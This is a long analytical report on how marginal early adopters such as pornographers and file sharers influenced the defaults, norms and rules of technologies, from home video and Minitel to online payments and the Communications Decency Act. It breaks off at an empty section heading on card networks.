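# How early adopters on the margins shape the norms and defaults of new AI capabilities

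## Who marginal early adopters are and how they could shape a technology

A "deepfake" is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. KQED traces the word to the user name of "deepfakes", a member of the discussion site Reddit who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. People who would never watch such a video now use the word for the whole technology. Journalists and historians tell similar stories about home video and online payment, in which people whom respectable firms avoid take up something new and some of what they do with it spreads to everyone else. People have long disputed how much spreads this way, and whether things would have gone differently without these users.

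A marginal early adopter is someone who takes up a technology early for a use that is illegal, stigmatised or far riskier than most users would accept. "Marginal" describes the use, not the number of users, which may be in the millions. The term covers drug dealers as well as hobbyists who break no law but accept unusual danger.

Marginal early adopters might change a technology's defaults or its norms. A default is what a product does or allows when the user changes no settings, such as whether an image generator will draw a nude. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about acceptable use. A firm can reverse a default overnight, but it cannot reverse a norm that quickly.

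### Rogers, von Hippel and Flowers

The classic research on how innovations spread gives the first users a small role. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers sorted people by how soon they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5 per cent), early adopters (the next 13.5 per cent), an early and a late majority (34 per cent each) and laggards (the last 16 per cent). The percentages come from dividing a bell curve at its standard deviations, so they are a convention rather than a finding. The Open University's *Adopter categorisation* points out that an "innovator" in this scheme is someone who adopts first and need not have invented anything.

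Rogers held that members of a group often see its most innovative member as a deviant with little credibility, so that person persuades few of them. Opinion leaders do the persuading instead, and people respect them partly because they keep to the group's norms. On this account, pornographers and fraudsters who adopt a technology early should persuade few other people to use it.

But Rogers was mostly explaining how people come to copy their neighbours, as when a Korean villager decides whether to use contraception. Marginal users can also influence a technology without persuading anyone, by changing it before more respectable users see it. The University of Wisconsin Extension's summary of Rogers includes a similar caveat that people adapt a technology to their own needs, so what the majority adopts may differ from what the first users had.

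Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation by users, built a theory on that possibility. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he defined lead users as people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. Because they stand to gain so much, they often build one themselves. Ordinary users are poor guides to future products because familiarity with existing ones limits what they can imagine. In one experiment that von Hippel cites, people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers were less likely to think of bending it into a hook. He proposed that firms treat lead users as a "need-forecasting laboratory".

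He and Glen Urban tried the method on software for designing circuit boards. They first identified a trend, the increasingly dense packing of components, and then screened 136 users to see how far along it they were. Using a statistical grouping, they identified a more advanced set of users, 87 per cent of whom used surface-mounted components, compared with 56 per cent of the rest.

A marginal early adopter is a lead user only if the need turns out to be general, and that depends a good deal on how one describes the need. For example, most people will never want a forged sex video of an actress, but many, including film-makers, might want software that swaps faces without any programming. Von Hippel's procedure guards against choosing a description just because it makes the adopter look like a lead user, since the researcher has to name the trend first, whereas people who tell stories about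 pornography and technology usually name it afterwards.

The closest concept to marginal early adopters is the outlaw user, which *Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, 2006) defines as someone who actively opposes or ignores the limits that standards, products or laws place on them. Examples include people who modify products, share files illegally or break into computers. Unlike lead users, whom manufacturers seek out, outlaw users often hide from manufacturers, but firms still adopt their work. Counter-Strike began in 1999 as an amateur modification of the game Half-Life, whose developer, Valve, later acquired it and hired the lead modifier.

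Flowers conceded that some outlaws only want to break the limits a manufacturer has set and do not foreshadow wider demand. Outlaws also differ a little from marginal early adopters. Someone who buys lawful pornography on a new device breaks no limits, and an outlaw may start using a technology long after ordinary users do.

### Four routes of influence

The simplest thing an early user can contribute is money. A new device tends to be expensive and have few uses, so its maker needs buyers with an unusually strong reason to want it. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, drawing on the historian Jonathan Coopersmith, gives the example of the first video recorders, which were very expensive but which pornography gave people a reason to buy. Early sales can keep a maker in business until prices fall, but they don't necessarily change the product, because the maker earns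 the same from any buyer. Early buyers have a lasting effect only if the maker designs for them or their purchases decide between rival products.

Users can also build tools that later users inherit. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that by mid-January 2018, members of the deepfake forums had produced FakeApp, a program that made the method easy to run. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a research survey, describes several open-source face-swapping tools that developers based on the Reddit poster's original network. Someone who downloads one of these tools for a harmless purpose starts from choices that the forum's members made.

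Early adopters can also shape a technology when firms observe how they use it and design for that use. The music-sharing service Napster had 26.4 million users at its peak in February 2001. Most of its appeal was that people could copy songs without paying, and it shut down that July after losing in court. Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 and had sold more than a billion downloads by February 2006. Flowers thinks Apple's launch probably depended on the demand for downloaded music that Napster had built up.

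Marginal users can shape a product this way only while they account for much of the use a firm can see, and some products never go through such a period. *Beyond the hype* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026) reports a survey of 344 people who used ChatGPT in its first four months. It identifies four types of user, only one of them truly tech-savvy, and describes early usage as a roadmap for wider adoption. None of the four types is defined by illicit use. The survey was not designed to count marginal users, so it cannot show that they were rare, but it does show that cautious and sceptical people tried ChatGPT almost immediately.

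The remaining route is scandal, in which a marginal use harms or offends people and the firm, a legislature or an intermediary responds. Intermediaries are companies that others depend on to reach users or get paid, such as card networks, app stores, search engines and web hosts. In Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, players could unlock hidden sexual scenes known as Hot Coffee, and their discovery led to an adults-only rating for the whole game. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018 under public pressure and, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts, tightened its site-wide rules on involuntary pornography.

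Scandal should be treated separately from buying, building and observed usage because it often produces the opposite of what the users wanted. The deepfake posters were looking for a place to post, but their posts led to a rule against it. This is still influence, since the rule binds people who never saw the forum, but it requires different evidence. Inherited code or a copied feature can show that users shaped a product. Evidence that they provoked a rule comes from when the rule appeared and what the people who wrote it were reacting to.

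A response can also change the rules without ending the activity. Blocking an activity in one place or service can move it to another, which is called displacement. Many members of the banned forum moved to a site called MrDeepFakes. Similarly, as Napster's closure approached, file sharers took up Gnutella, a network with no central server for a court to shut down.

### How a small group could tip a market

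The economist W. Brian Arthur offered one explanation for why a few early users would still matter after millions of others arrive. He presented it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the best-known version in 1989. His argument rests on increasing returns, which means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Railway gauges are a standard example, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines share it. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, also uses this example.

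Suppose two products, A and B, compete. Half of all users prefer A by 10 units of value and half prefer B by 10, and everyone gains 0.1 for each other user of the product they choose. Someone who prefers B therefore compares 10 + 0.1 × (users of B) with 0.1 × (users of A), and picks A once

users of A − users of B > 10 / 0.1 = 100.

If A has 250 users and B has 160, the lead of 90 is worth 9 units and this person still picks B. If A has 270 users, the lead of 110 is worth 11 units and this person picks A. From then on, newcomers of both kinds pick A, and each one widens the gap. The lead at which the market tips is the strength of the preference divided by the gain per additional user, so a market tips more easily when preferences are weak and network effects are strong.

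Arthur had the two kinds of user arrive in random order. The lead then changes like the running score in a game of coin tosses until it passes 100 in either direction. With these numbers, that takes about 10,000 arrivals on average. Nobody can predict the winner from people's tastes, and the winner may not be the better product.

Marginal early adopters matter in this model because they do not arrive at random. If 101 people with a shared reason to prefer A arrive first, A wins the market immediately, however many people follow. Even if only 50 such people arrive first and later arrivals are random, A's chance of winning rises from one in two to about three in four.

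The assumptions are strict. Each person chooses once and for good, based on what each product is worth now and not on a guess about which will win. No firm owns A or B, so nobody cuts a price or copies a feature to catch up. The gains from additional users never level off. Arthur showed that if they do, the two products can share the market. If there are no such gains, an early lead shrinks to nothing as a share of the total.

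An early lead also disappears when it is small and later users have different tastes. If A leads by 60 users and two in three newcomers prefer B, the lead shrinks by an average of one for every three newcomers and is gone after about 180. A marginal group may well be in this position, with a modest head start and a general public that wants something else.

This kind of lock-in is most plausible for things that many parties share and no one controls, such as file formats or a common codebase, and much less plausible for a setting that one company can change in its next update. It can also apply to norms. Arthur's first example was a convention, the side of the road that drivers on an island come to use.

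### The strong thesis and the sceptical reply

The popular version of the thesis is the slogan "Sex is a virus that infects new technology first", which *Desire is the mother of invention?* traces to an article in the first issue of *Wired*. Jacobin's 2026 interview with Patricia Nilsson, *Online Pornography Created the Model for Platform Capitalism*, still defends the thesis, presenting online pornography as a profound influence on how platforms hold attention.

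Mischa Gerrard put the idea more carefully in *Why Extremist Innovation Happens First in Sexualised Digital Spaces*, an essay for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. She proposed a "Feminised Testbed Hypothesis", which holds that destabilising technologies tend to mature in sexualised settings before political, criminal and extremist groups take them up. She named four conditions that make experimenting easier there: high engagement, weak or uneven enforcement, platforms that amplify whatever draws attention, and the low value society places on the people most often targeted. She concluded that those who monitor extremism should treat such spaces as an early warning.

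Gerrard's conditions improve on the slogan because they imply where the pattern should fail, such as in places with strict enforcement or little amplification. But the essay is conceptual, and it does not trace any particular technique from a sexualised forum to an extremist one, with dates and the people who carried it. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether the first forum was a testbed for the second or the two groups picked up the same tool separately.

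Sceptics make two objections, and the first is about how people choose the cases. Rehn (2026), in *Does Pornography Occasionally Drive Innovation?*, called pornography a great story but "a mediocre theory of innovation". His main example is the belief that adult films decided the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, also rejects that belief. People remember the technologies that succeeded after pornographers adopted them. A fair test would also count those that pornographers adopted but everyone else ignored, and those that spread without pornographers.

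Selection can hide cases as well as inflate them. *Sex Workers Built the Internet*, an online history centred on sex workers, criticises standard accounts for leaving out stigmatised people. Outlaw users who conceal themselves also leave few records. The selection objection is therefore a reason to distrust any tally of famous examples, but it does not show that there is no effect.

The other objection is that marginal users may come early only because they have less to lose, without causing a technology to spread that was already on its way to everybody. In the deepfake case, for example, work at the chip company NVIDIA inspired the Reddit poster's algorithm, and academic researchers independently produced several other methods, according to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021). Convincing face swaps would very probably have arrived without him, though under another name.

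### Three questions for each case

A claim that marginal users shaped a technology therefore has to survive three questions.

1. Were marginal users early and numerous? Shares of users, sales or traffic can answer this. An anecdote about a first user cannot.
2. Did they change a default, norm or rule that would otherwise have been different? This is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is a comparison with a similar product or country where such users were absent, or a record of why a firm or legislature acted.
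3. Did the change last once ordinary users arrived? Many early customs disappear when a firm starts to court the general public.

Napster's 26.4 million users were early, but the evidence that they changed what followed is weaker. Flowers's view of iTunes is an informed judgement with no comparison to support it, and some company might have sold downloads anyway. The convenience of getting a single song over the internet lasted, but iTunes charged for each song and sold it with copy protection.

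## Pornographic films and the home video recorder

People who say that pornography drives technology often cite home video, and they usually conflate two claims. The first is that pornography helped create the market for films sold or rented on tape. The second is that it decided the contest between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, two incompatible types of video recorder. The evidence supports a modest version of the first claim, but the second is almost certainly false.

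### Early buyers of recorded tapes

Betamax went on sale in the United States in autumn 1975. According to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *A History of Home Video and Video Game Retailing*, the first model came in a console with a television and cost $2,495, and the recorder alone cost $1,400 the following spring. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, Coopersmith (2000) argued that pornography interested people in the machines despite the price, because home viewing seemed more private and was easier to arrange. Video shop staff similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *Women Form Big Market for Hard-Core Porn Tapes* (1985) that many of their customers would never have let anyone see them entering an adult cinema.

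Coopersmith's best-known figures come from the American Heritage article on his work. According to the article, explicit tapes reached the shops in 1977, a year before Hollywood's, and over the next few years they made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold. By the mid-1980s their share had fallen below a quarter. The article dates from about 2000, although its web page has shown a date of August 2026. It discusses a book published in 2000, and the column it ran in appeared in the magazine's September 2000 issue.

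Pornography's head start on videocassette was a few months at most, not a year. According to the Entertainment Merchants Association's chronology, Magnetic Video began selling feature films on cassette in November 1977. These films found buyers almost immediately. Magnetic Video's founder, Andre Blay, sold them by post for $49.95 each. The reference publisher EBSCO puts his sales at 40,000 cassettes by March 1978 and over 200,000 more by the end of that year, when Twentieth Century-Fox bought him out for $7.2 million. Warner Bros. followed Fox into the business in 1979.

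The claim that pornography made up more than half of early sales is harder to check. *American Heritage* attributes it to Coopersmith but does not name the underlying data. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, a chapter from about 1984, gives trade totals for 1979 but does not separate pornography from other tapes. A majority is believable, given how few other films were on sale, but it is best treated as a rough estimate.

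For the mid-1980s there are several estimates, all from the trade:

- Adult films made up 14 per cent of the wholesale volume of recorded cassettes in 1983, according to figures from a trade newsletter and an investment firm that Waterman reproduces.
- They made up about 14 per cent of cassette sales in 1984, worth some $100 million, and an estimated 25 per cent of rentals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats*.
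- They made up about 13 per cent of video dealers' business in 1986, according to the dealers' own association, whose estimate appears in Groskaufmanis, in *What Films We May Watch*, a 1988 law review comment.

These estimates fit Coopersmith's claim that the share was below a quarter, but they are less consistent with each other than they seem. Waterman reports that rentals were 80 to 99 per cent of retailers' transactions. If a quarter of rentals were pornographic, at least a fifth of all transactions were too, well above the dealers' 13 per cent. The estimates cover different years and may count different things, and dealers who feared prosecution had a reason to give a low number.

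The US Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, which reported in 1986, did little to establish pornography's market share. It concluded that Americans lived in a society "unquestionably pervaded by sexual explicitness", which is a judgement about how visible pornography had become. Groskaufmanis discusses the commission at length but took his market figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on industry sources.

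### Most owners were recording television

Even if the majority figure is right, the market for recorded cassettes was small. By Waterman's totals, dealers bought 10 million blank cassettes in 1979 and only 2.6 million recorded ones. If just over half of the recorded cassettes were pornographic, they numbered about 1.3 million, or one in ten of all the cassettes dealers bought. Surveys consistently found that people mainly used their recorders for "time-shifting", taping a television programme to watch later.

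*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), a detailed history of the two formats, reports that three-quarters of American video recorder owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes. So at most a quarter can have bought pornographic ones, though others may have borrowed or rented them. In 1983, 40 per cent of owners still never used prerecorded tapes, and only 8 per cent called them important.

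Some people may still have bought a recorder mainly for pornography and then used it mostly for television. Fewer than one in a hundred American households owned a recorder in 1979. In *The Erotic Engine*, quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, Patchen Barss argues that pornography's customers, who would pay high prices for machines and tapes, kept everyone from manufacturers to local rental shops in business.

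That is plausible for the shops but doubtful for the manufacturers. According to Cusumano and colleagues, demand in the first years grew faster than producers could supply it, and annual output in Japan passed a million machines in 1978, so manufacturers did not depend on a minority of American customers to survive. Pornography probably sped up the growth of tape shops by giving them something to sell while most studios were still holding back, but there is no good evidence of how much.

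### Early prominence, then decline

Coopersmith found the same pattern in several technologies. Pornography is prominent while a device is new and expensive, and as prices fall its importance diminishes "relatively, but not absolutely". The tape figures fit this rather well. Pornography made up half of the 2.6 million recorded tapes of 1979, or 1.3 million. Dealers bought 9.5 million tapes in 1983, and about 1.3 million of those were pornographic, assuming that pornography's 14 per cent share of the money was also its share of the tapes. On these rough numbers, sales of pornographic tapes held steady while sales of other tapes grew about sixfold.

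His other examples include the camcorder and Minitel, a French online service that preceded the web. The camcorder evidence is thin, consisting largely of a business reporter's remark in 1978 that sex was an "open secret" as the biggest market for the cameras. Around 2000, American Heritage described them as a product for practically every family with children.

A group whose share of a market's sales falls from half to a seventh gradually loses influence over what producers make, unless something from the early period has become fixed. The tape format did become fixed, so the VHS story would be important if it were true.

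### Why VHS beat Betamax

In the popular account, Sony refused to allow pornography on Betamax, JVC did not object to it on VHS, and buyers chose the format that had it. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* repeated a version of this story, listing VHS among the winning media that pornographers had "unerringly picked".

Sony could not have kept pornography off Betamax. It made the machines and blank tape, but it did not publish films or approve what others published. A film company took a master tape to a duplicating house, where hundreds of recorders copied it at once. Sony refused to copy pornography in its own facilities, but independent duplicators had no such rule. Hall suspects that Sony's policy gave rise to the story that it kept pornography off Betamax. According to Esquire Middle East's *Is it true that the adult video market was the deciding factor?*, pornographic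 film companies released their work in both formats to sell as many copies as possible.

The timing is also wrong. Beta had 58 per cent of production over the years 1975 to 1977 and fell behind in 1978, when most owners were not buying recorded tapes of any kind. Cusumano and colleagues give these production figures:

| Year | Beta recorders | VHS recorders | Beta share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
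| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44,761,000 | 0.3% |

Beta's sales rose every year until 1984, when VHS outsold it by about four to one. But its share of the rapidly growing market was falling, and Cusumano and colleagues trace that decline to decisions Sony and its rivals made between 1974 and 1977.

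Sony wanted other firms to adopt Betamax, but on its own terms. It had earlier agreed a common design for a professional recorder with JVC and Matsushita, JVC's much larger parent company, and Sony's engineers thought the compromise had held them back. When Sony showed Betamax to other companies in late 1974, it had already begun preparing its factory, so they could accept or reject the design but hardly change it. In July 1975 the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi asked for a licence to make Betamax machines. Sony refused, saying the design was not yet finished.

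Hitachi also needed a supplier of complete machines to sell under its own name until it could build them. Sony was unwilling to do this at the time, but JVC agreed and began shipping VHS recorders to Hitachi in December 1976 and to Sharp and Mitsubishi early in 1977. JVC also let its partners help develop the format. It then made similar arrangements with European brands such as Telefunken, Thomson and Thorn, so by 1978 almost every European brand not allied with the Dutch firm Philips, which had its own format, had chosen VHS.

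RCA, a leading seller of televisions, was the company to win over in the United States. It had tested 200 recorders of its own with customers in 1974 and concluded that a machine had to record for at least two hours. The first Betamax could record for only one. RCA also turned down JVC, which could not make enough machines, and began talking to Matsushita. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a recorder that "could record a football game", which required at least three hours.

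Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem. They halved the width of each track and ran the tape more slowly, and within two months they had a four-hour machine. JVC's staff objected that this spoiled the picture. By the end of March, Matsushita had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 recorders that year. Other American brands, including GE, Magnavox and Sylvania, then adopted VHS because they expected RCA's choice to win.

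Matsushita could also make more recorders than any other manufacturer. In 1978 it could make 100,000 a month, while all the Beta manufacturers together could make 65,000. This helped RCA undercut Sony. Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita, and demanded new terms.

Sceptics of the pornography story often credit tape length instead. Barss treats it as the only cause, and Hall as one of two, alongside licensing. Tape length did matter, especially to RCA, but it isn't a sufficient explanation. JVC launched its two-hour machine in October 1976, and Sony had one five months later, before any VHS recorder was on sale in America. Sony was slower to answer the four-hour VHS machine, and didn't offer four and a half hours until March 1979. But Beta kept losing share even after that. Neither format ever held more than a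 temporary lead in features, price or picture quality, according to Cusumano and colleagues, but VHS had more companies making and selling it.

Recorded tapes began to affect the contest later. As rental shops spread in the early 1980s, they stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and new customers bought VHS machines because the shops had more tapes for them. Arthur's model describes this kind of feedback. By one estimate, VHS already brought in 70 to 90 per cent of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980. The shops also stocked pornography, but in 1983 it accounted for 14 per cent of wholesale volume, compared with 67 per cent for cinema films. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won in the long run even without the feedback from recorded tapes, which mainly ensured that Beta did not survive as a minority format.

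In Arthur's model, a small early group can tip a market only if its members share a preference for one product. Pornography's customers could buy what they wanted on both VHS and Betamax, so it gave them no reason to prefer one format. Pornographers' preference also failed to decide a later contest between two high-definition discs, Blu-ray and HD-DVD. According to Digital Trends, many people expected HD-DVD to win because pornographic film companies preferred it, but Blu-ray won.

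### What lasted

None of the video recorder's technical defaults appears to come from pornography. RCA made the best-documented request for a feature, which it wanted for football.

The habit of buying or renting films to watch privately did last. Home video brought in 7 per cent of film revenue in 1980 and 38.6 per cent in 1990, according to the film history *The Brave New Ancillary World*. Pornography was among the first products sold this way, but the habit had other sources. American camera shops had quietly rented out pornographic films for home projectors after the Second World War, so even pornographic rental was older than videotape. By 1983, 29 per cent of British households had a video recorder, compared with 10 per cent in the United States. Cusumano and colleagues attribute Europe's lead to a smaller choice of television channels, and they note that the British already rented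 their television sets, so renting tapes was a small step. Pornography may still have contributed, but this evidence suggests that rental would have spread without it.

The rules for home video came mostly from disputes over Hollywood's copyrights. American copyright law let a shop rent out a cassette it had bought without paying the studio again. Studios tried to get round this by setting their own rental terms. In December 1980 Disney offered shops a licence to rent its tapes for 13 weeks, and a month later Columbia proposed red cassettes for rental and black ones for sale, according to the Entertainment Merchants Association. The right to record at home came out of a lawsuit that film companies brought against Sony. An appeals court ruled against Sony in 1981 but did not order Betamax off the market. By then recorders were popular enough to make a ban politically unwise, according to the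 Museum of Broadcast Communications. Most of the people using them were taping television. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that selling the machines did not make Sony liable for copyright infringement.

Pornography's clearest effect on a norm, though a contested one, was in obscenity law. Since 1973, American courts had judged whether a work was obscene partly by "contemporary community standards". People bought pornographic tapes because they could watch them in private. Industry executives estimated that about three-quarters of video shops carried pornography by the mid-1980s, and these were often suburban shops that also stocked Disney cartoons. Groskaufmanis reports that defendants in other obscenity cases successfully cited those shops as evidence of what their community tolerated.

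That gave opponents of pornography a reason to target video shops. The 1986 commission, which the government had set up partly out of concern about video recorders and cable television, called for more prosecutions. Federal indictments for adult obscenity rose from 10 in 1986 to 71 in 1987, and some video shop owners faced racketeering charges. The country's largest video wholesaler and its largest franchise chain had already stopped handling pornography. Private viewing was never in much danger, because in 1969, six years before the first Betamax, the Supreme Court had protected the possession of obscene films at home.

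## Adult websites and the rules for payment, liability and age checks

Pornography had a bigger role in online services than in the contest between VHS and Betamax. Adult firms were among the first to make money on the web, and disputes about them led to laws and payment rules that now affect people who never visit their sites. At least for the technology, the evidence supports a much smaller role than popular accounts claim. Benes, in *How porn has been secretly behind the rise of the internet*, credits pornographers with popularising online shopping, streaming, affiliate marketing and the internet itself.

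### Minitel

France had a mass online market a decade before the web. Between 1983 and 1991, the state telephone operator gave away about 5 million Minitels, terminals with a screen and keyboard that connected to online services over the telephone line. According to American Heritage, between a third and a half of early Minitel traffic was sexual.

The figures in the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) fit that range for 1987, when people spent about 2 million hours a month on "personals", mostly sex chat lines, close to half of all consumer use. A year later, personals accounted for 35 per cent of consumer use outside the telephone directory and 19 per cent of all use, including by businesses. By 1992 these shares had fallen to 27 and 15 per cent. Total time on personals fell from a rate of about 24 million hours a year in 1987 to roughly 14 million in 1988, and had recovered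 only to about 17 million by 1992. Sex chat on Minitel therefore declined in absolute terms, not just relative to other uses as in Coopersmith's pattern.

The OECD attributes most of Minitel's growth from 1983 to 1987 to the personals. But the terminals were free, so sex-chat firms did not have to persuade anyone to buy one. They also did not design the billing system, which was Minitel's great advantage over the early web. The operator added service charges to the customer's telephone bill and passed a share to the provider, so users needed no card or subscription. The operator had also created an electronic telephone directory, which 85 per cent of users consulted in a given month in 1988. Without sex chat, Minitel would still have existed but would probably have grown more slowly.

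Sex chat changed Minitel's rules. Members of parliament and the press objected to it, and many companies barred the main consumer number from their office terminals. The telecommunications minister, Gérard Longuet, called it immoral to spend billions in public funds so that a few chat services could get rich. In 1987 and 1988 the government and the operator introduced a code of conduct, a committee to handle disputes over access numbers, and separate tariffs for different kinds of service. They also began advertising Minitel to businesses. Personals nonetheless remained second only to the directory among consumer services.

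### Card payments, subscriptions, affiliates and live video

Sellers on the web had no telephone company to collect the money, so they had to find their own ways to charge. Nobody knows how much adult sites earned. Estimates for 1997 collected in *Sex Sells* (Rose, 1997) ranged from just over $100 million for the United States to $3 billion worldwide. Visitor numbers are less doubtful. A market research firm found that 30 per cent of American households with internet access visited an adult site at least once a month.

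Adult firms were early users of online card payment, but they did not invent the secure form of it. Pornography and gambling sites were making substantial profits by 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Electronic Marketplace*. In the summer of 1994, a man in Philadelphia had sent his encrypted card number to buy a Sting album for $12.48, and the New York Times reported this as the first secure purchase of its kind. Techdirt's *Error 402* (2023) points out that people had already been buying things online less securely. An industry group, CommerceNet, also demonstrated secure card payments in 1994.

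Pornographers have a better claim to have developed billing services for merchants whom banks disliked. Teknovatøren's *Introducing the porn industry* (2019) singles out Richard Gordon, whose company, Electronic Card Systems, saw an opportunity in serving them. In 1997 Seth Warshavsky, a phone-sex entrepreneur who had moved to the web, launched a payment company that could take an encrypted card number, charge a telephone bill or debit a bank account. But Microsoft was offering its own online wallet at about the same time. *American Heritage* credits pornographers with some of the systems that verify online payments, but doesn't name any. Pornographers probably built some early payment systems, but there is no good evidence that today's systems descend from those.

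The evidence on subscriptions is stronger, though it shows that adult sites made money from them, not that they invented them. Rose found that sex sites were almost the only sellers of online content making money in 1997. USA Today had cut its website's monthly fee from $15 to $13 and then dropped it, and the Wall Street Journal was the only major print publication that charged for its whole site. A few years later, adult sites were charging $20 to $40 a month, according to *The Adult Online Entertainment Industry*, part of a 2002 National Academies report on children and online pornography. Most subscribers left within a month. Adult firms showed that people would pay for pornography online, but other publishers could not simply copy them, because readers could get news for free and wanted it less.

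In affiliate marketing, a seller pays other websites for sending it visitors or customers. Warshavsky's company paid some 1,100 sites two and a half cents for each visitor they sent. Another 300 sites ran its live video and kept 35 per cent of the revenue. The industry later used several kinds of payment side by side, which the National Academies describe with typical prices:

- about $3 for every thousand times a site displayed an advertisement
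- about 5 cents for each visitor who clicked on one, or 20 cents if the site's visitors were unusually likely to subscribe
- half of the first month's fee for each visitor who subscribed

Adult firms adopted referral payments early and used them heavily, but a music shop and a florist have at least as good a claim to have started them. The music shop CDNow began paying other sites for referrals in November 1994, and the florist PC Flowers & Gifts had about 2,600 affiliates on the web by 1995. Warshavsky's first site opened in January 1996, and Amazon's affiliate programme, which became the usual model, followed that July.

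Live video is the best example of pornography paying for new technology. Warshavsky tried CU-SeeMe, a video program from Cornell University, and thought the results were "crap". He then saw a Vancouver company's live broadcast from a strip club and copied the idea. At first, customers had to install StreamWorks, a program from another firm, Xing Technology, to watch. Live video brought in 65 per cent of the traffic to his sites, and he said he had put about $3 million into the sites. His staff worked on compressing pages to load over slow modems. Another adult company, Virtual Dreams, spent half of its $700,000 monthly profit on improving its interactive technology, according to American Heritage.

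Universities and software companies had invented online video, and adult firms paid to make it work for ordinary customers. Their spending probably sped this up, although nobody has measured by how much. In *The Irresistible Rise of Porn*, Bakker and Taalas (2007) similarly found that the industry as a whole moves quickly into new media and finds cheap ways to make money there, but saw "no evidence" that it develops technologies of its own to sustain a market. The last claim is slightly too strong, given the billing companies, but it is closer to the record than the popular account.

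### The Rimm study and the Communications Decency Act

Adult material had a clearer effect on American law. In 1995 the Georgetown Law Journal published a study of online pornography by Martin Rimm, a 30-year-old undergraduate in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. He had analysed 917,410 file descriptions from "adult" bulletin boards that people paid to dial into. Separately, he counted images on Usenet, a large set of public discussion groups. His most famous finding was that 83.5 per cent of the images on Usenet were pornographic.

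Time magazine had exclusive early access to the study and made it the cover story of 3 July 1995. *Online Erotica* repeated some of Rimm's more lurid results, such as a claim that demand for certain images doubled when the seller described them with the word "choking". Before publication, the reporter asked for comment from Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Godwin could not comment reliably because a non-disclosure agreement kept him from reading the study.

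The main figure in Rimm's study did not hold up once outsiders could read the work. *Cyberporn*, an article in the journal First Monday, sets out the criticisms. David Post, a legal scholar, showed that Rimm had looked at only 32 Usenet groups, all of them for sharing files. In one week, people posted 5,033 images to those groups, of which 4,206 went to the 17 groups that contained some pornography. The figure of 83.5 per cent was therefore the share of images posted to those 17 groups, and some of those images may not have been pornographic. From Rimm's other numbers, Post calculated that fewer than one in 200 internet messages was associated with groups containing pornographic images. Rimm's survey of the web had found nine sites with what he classed as pornography.

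Brian Reid, who wrote the software that Rimm used to measure Usenet readership, found that Rimm had also counted files as downloaded when the software had recorded only that they were offered to someone. Reid thought the readership data came from one university in one month, and students at a technical university may not have resembled other internet users.

The Senate passed the Communications Decency Act before Time's cover story appeared, although people often say the study produced the Act. Senator James Exon introduced his proposal in February 1995, and the Senate approved it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June. Senator Charles Grassley then cited the study in Congress to support a similar bill of his own. Congress was already alarmed, but the study may have helped the Act through its remaining stages.

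President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for sending "indecent" material to someone under 18 or displaying "patently offensive" sexual material online where a minor could see it. A site had a defence if it checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card.

The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act in June 1997, in Reno v. ACLU. Adults have a constitutional right to see indecent material that is not obscene, and the Court held that the Act suppressed much of it to protect children. The wording was also vague enough to threaten discussions of contraception or prison rape. Most people who published for free could not have afforded to check credit cards, and the government had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail.

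Section 230 survived because it was a separate part of the same Act and the plaintiffs had not challenged it. Its main provision protects a website from being sued as the publisher of what its users post, and another protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Irish Times' *True love waits until we go online* attributes Section 230 to an argument about pornography, which is only partly right, because the immediate cause was a libel case. In May 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, partly because Prodigy screened posts to keep its service suitable for families. A service that screened nothing would have faced less legal risk. Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted to remove that penalty for moderating and offered their proposal as an alternative to Exon's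 criminal ban, but Congress enacted both.

Without the panic over pornography, Congress might still have dealt with the Prodigy ruling, but probably not so quickly or so broadly. The indecency provisions, which were aimed at adult material, lasted 16 months. Section 230 is still in force after 30 years and mostly protects companies that have nothing to do with pornography, though Congress narrowed it in 2018 for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking.

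Worry about children also made filtering the default on many public library and school computers. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required it as a condition of federal funding. The American Library Association had opposed filters because they also block lawful material, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003. *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that an adult can ask a librarian to switch the filter off. The law does not require the library to agree, however.

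### How card networks came to write content rules

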